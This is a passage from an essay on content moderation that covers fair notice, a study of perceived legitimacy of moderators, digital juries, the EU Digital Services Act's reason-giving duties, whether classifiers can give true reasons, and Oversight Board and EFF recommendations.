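One reply is that people also use discretion when they apply written rules. In 2024 a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions. Meta's software had flagged the video 45 times under the company's written policy on violence and incitement. One human reviewer then found a violation and another did not. Meta's policy experts found no violation, and the Board agreed. Someone who had read the whole policy could not have predicted the first reviewer's decision.

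The other reply is that a learned standard is easier to test. A researcher can run 100,000 posts through a classifier and see how it treats each one, as Hartmann and colleagues did on a larger scale with commercial services. Nobody could ask a team of reviewers that many questions. A forum could also let members check a comment's score before posting it, which would tell them more than a rule like "Be civil" does.

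The first reply shows that a written policy doesn't guarantee fair notice, but a policy can still be useful. Even "Be civil" lets the cyclist's friend argue that teasing an old friend is civil, and the moderator has to answer her.

Testing mainly helps whoever has access to the model, and the results may be out of date after the next retraining. It also can't show whether the classifier's decisions are right unless people agree on the right answers. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for continual testing on the users most at risk, because an average can hide their problems. But a user who learns from such a test that her comment would score 0.83 still doesn't know why, and she may start avoiding a harmless subject.

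The objection is therefore stronger when people can't contest a decision than when they merely lack notice of the standard. Its strength also depends on the penalty. If the forum only deletes a comment, its author can rephrase it and try again. Closing someone's account under a standard they had no way to discover is much harder to defend. A forum that can't state its rule could still give some notice by publishing a few dozen examples of comments it allows and comments it removes.

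### Does it matter who decides?

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues tested whether people accept a decision more readily from some decision-makers than from others. They collected 58 Facebook posts that people might consider incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 people whether Facebook should remove them, and chose nine that had divided opinion.

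In the main experiment, 93 American Facebook users each saw four decisions about these posts. The researchers attributed one to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. They chose at random whether each post was removed or left up. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions weren't real. After each decision, they answered five questions, such as whether they could trust the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a score between 5 and 25.

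Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Their 1.0-point lead over contractors could be due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to do better than experts, because juries represent ordinary users.

Agreement with the outcome mattered far more than the process did. Participants who strongly agreed with a decision scored the process about 7.4 points higher than those who strongly disagreed. By the same estimate, the gap between mild agreement and mild disagreement would be about 3.7 points, still twice the largest gap between processes. One of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision itself, which agreement would naturally raise, but analyzing the questions separately gave consistent results.

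At the end, participants compared the four processes directly:

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithms | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panels | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Juries of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half the participants considered algorithms the most impartial, and nearly half considered contractors the least impartial. Yet contractors help train moderation algorithms, as Pan and colleagues mention. A platform could therefore make a standard seem more neutral just by training software on the contractors' decisions.

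The experiment probably exaggerates how much agreement matters for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose divisive ones. The participants were also bystanders who had read only short descriptions of each process, and people whose own posts had been removed might have answered differently. More fundamentally, the study measured whether people accept a decision-maker's authority, not whether the decision-maker deserves it, and most users might accept a panel that treats a minority unfairly.

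Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft the guidelines for moderators and hear appeals in the most controversial cases. The experts would then influence many decisions without having to review every post.

### Juries of real users

Fan and Zhang proposed digital juries in 2020. A platform would select a group of its users to discuss a case and agree on what to do about it. These jurors would hear each other's arguments, whereas jury learning only predicts how individual raters would vote.

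Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, built a working jury system. For two weeks, liberal and conservative participants read feeds of political posts. Reddit's usual moderators had moderated some feeds, and juries of other participants had moderated others. The choice of system had no significant effect on readers' political polarisation, and readers viewed the content of the two kinds of feed similarly. Jurors considered the process fair and were satisfied with the verdicts, but conservative jurors thought the process a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberal jurors did.

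These jurors were more positive about juries than Pan's participants, who often worried that jurors would impose their own views. The difference may be that these jurors had taken part in a jury. If trust comes from taking part, a platform would have to involve many of its users to benefit.

A platform could not convene a jury for every post, but it could have juries decide a sample and train a classifier on their verdicts, an approach neither study tested. The labels would then come from users who knew they were setting a standard and had heard the other side.

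### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act turns parts of the fair-notice argument into legal duties. The text published by the Council of the European Union requires an online platform to do the following:

- describe its restrictions in its terms, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language", and explain how it uses algorithms and human review to moderate;
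- send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their posts or accounts, which must cover the facts it relied on, any use of automation, the term or law at issue, why the content breaks it, and how to challenge the decision;
- publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of how accurate its automated tools are and how often they may be wrong;
- let users appeal free of charge for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions, which the platform may not make solely by automated means.

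Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must pay the body's fees if the user wins. Small companies are generally exempt from the reporting and appeal duties, but not from the duties to publish clear terms and give reasons.

The Act doesn't forbid platforms from using software trained on ratings, but a platform has to connect each removal to one of its terms. It also has to report the software's accuracy, and the Act's reporting article doesn't specify whose judgement counts as correct. A platform could satisfy the wording by measuring how often the software agrees with the platform's own reviewers.

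The duty to give reasons is similarly loose. A statement must be as precise and specific "as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the Act gives no benchmark for meeting this standard. Platforms submit their statements to a public database, which listed over 4.7 billion by mid-November 2026. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of them rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. How much a user learns from a statement therefore depends on how clearly the platform has written its terms and how well it explains the way it applied them.

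Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. In the best statement, the platform wrote that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. In another, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is tiny, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Users may also have received fuller explanations than these public entries. But the entries show that a legal duty to fill in a reason doesn't ensure that platforms explain their decisions.

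### Can a system trained only on ratings give a true reason?

The moderator's statement about the 0.83 score accurately describes how the classifier reached its decision. Saying that the software deleted the comment for breaking a rule against insults would be false, because no rule played any part in the decision.

The forum could ask a language model for a better explanation, and the model might write, "Your comment insulted another member." That could be a good reason to delete the comment, but the model composed it after the deletion, and the classifier may have reacted to something else. Brandes describes a similar problem with government agencies. American courts judge an agency's action by the grounds it gave at the time, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. This law doesn't bind platforms, but its logic applies to them, because a user who disproves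 an invented reason hasn't challenged the real cause of the removal.

If a platform says it flagged "You absolute idiot. Never change" because of the word "idiot", it can partly check that explanation by editing the comment. If the original scores 0.8 and "You absolute legend. Never change" scores only 0.1, the word "idiot" raised the score. If the edited comment still scores 0.8, the explanation is probably false. But a word can raise the score without being a good reason to flag the comment. On some subreddits, the word "mod" made classifiers flag harmless comments. Telling the commenters this would have been accurate, but it would not have justified the flags.

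To give true reasons, a platform needs to change how it decides. A system that decides by a vote among similar past cases can list the ones that determined the result. On appeal, a person can decide the case afresh and explain that decision. The explanation will be honest if the reviewer was willing to overturn the software's decision rather than only looking for a way to defend it. Human moderators can also invent reasons for decisions they made on instinct, though users can question them.

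A platform could also make the ratings part of its rule, for example: "We remove comments that most of a panel of our members would find hurtful." If the classifier is calibrated to that panel, its prediction that 83% of them would find a comment hurtful is a reason under the rule to remove it. The comment's author could challenge the prediction by asking for an actual panel to rate the comment.

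Outsiders would still need evidence that the stated reason was the one used. Brandes rewrote an invented record of a split decision to make it look unanimous, and the false version passed all four of his automatic checks. Only a comparison with a separate record, such as a log of the original votes, could reveal the change. For a classifier, the equivalent would be a log of the model version, score and threshold, kept where the staff who write the explanations can't alter it.

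### The Oversight Board and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published on 1 October 2026, opened a research project that will produce guidance for the whole industry. The Board thinks LLMs could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and improve moderation in languages with little training data. Its concerns include bias, invented output, difficulty with sarcasm and coded language, and whether the systems will protect human rights in a crisis.

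The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its advice could be better informed than outside research, but other people may be unable to check the evidence behind that advice. The Board asked the public six questions on matters such as when to send cases to human reviewers, how to handle appeals and how to audit the models, but none was directly about who should set the standards that the models enforce. In one response, CyberWell (2026) raised the problem of inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have large audiences and repeatedly spread hateful content. Better software won't solve that problem if a company chooses to treat such accounts differently.

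In July 2026, York and McSherry had made eight recommendations for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF. Six are for companies:

- use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them;
- disclose when and how they use it;
- regularly audit it for bias, especially in less-resourced languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones;
- let users appeal and supply missing context, and have human moderators decide the appeals promptly;
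- assess how moderation affects human rights, and publish the results;
- hold outside suppliers to the same principles.

The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or suppress particular expression.

On appeals, EFF asks for more than the Digital Services Act requires, because the Act lets software contribute to the decision as long as qualified staff supervise. The right to supply context would help the cyclist's friend most, because she could explain that they have ridden together for ten years. The first recommendation conflicts with Meta's plan to have AI do more than 90% of the review of some content. EFF's recommendations have no legal force, so their effect depends on companies adopting them or lawmakers making them legal duties.

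### Raters and moderators as accidental lawmakers

Large platforms officially separate making rules from enforcing them. Pan and colleagues note that contractors have limited discretion because they work from detailed guidelines with very little time per decision. Training software on contractors' decisions weakens this separation. When the guidelines don't settle a case, a contractor has to guess, and the software may learn thousands of these guesses as the standard for everyone. According to Bot Mutiny, one Meta employee told the Guardian that human reviewers are essential for "policy decisions" as well as nuanced ones.

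Crowd workers have even less reason to think they are making rules. Companies often ask them only whether a comment is toxic, and many people in Kumar's survey who called a comment toxic would not have removed it.

Moderators often review horrific material for little money, with devastating effects on their mental health, and EFF notes that the people who train AI models face similar conditions. EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inaccurate and inconsistent labels in datasets for languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few people who speak them. People who don't understand a community's language may therefore help set that community's standard.

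Volunteer moderators have a stronger claim to set standards, at least in their own communities. On Reddit, as Micek and Solovey explain, only a subreddit's moderators can make and enforce its rules. Members may have no vote, but they can leave and start a rival subreddit. Their freedom to leave doesn't justify using the moderators' decisions elsewhere. When developers pool removal decisions from many subreddits to build a tool for other forums, those decisions affect people who never joined the subreddits and so can't leave them.

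A platform can treat raters' answers as evidence of what people think, rather than as rules, and have a named person or body adopt the standard and take responsibility for it. It should also tell raters how it will use their answers. On the cycling forum, the moderator could publish the comments he plans to use as training examples, with his decision on each, and give members a month to object before the software learns from them.
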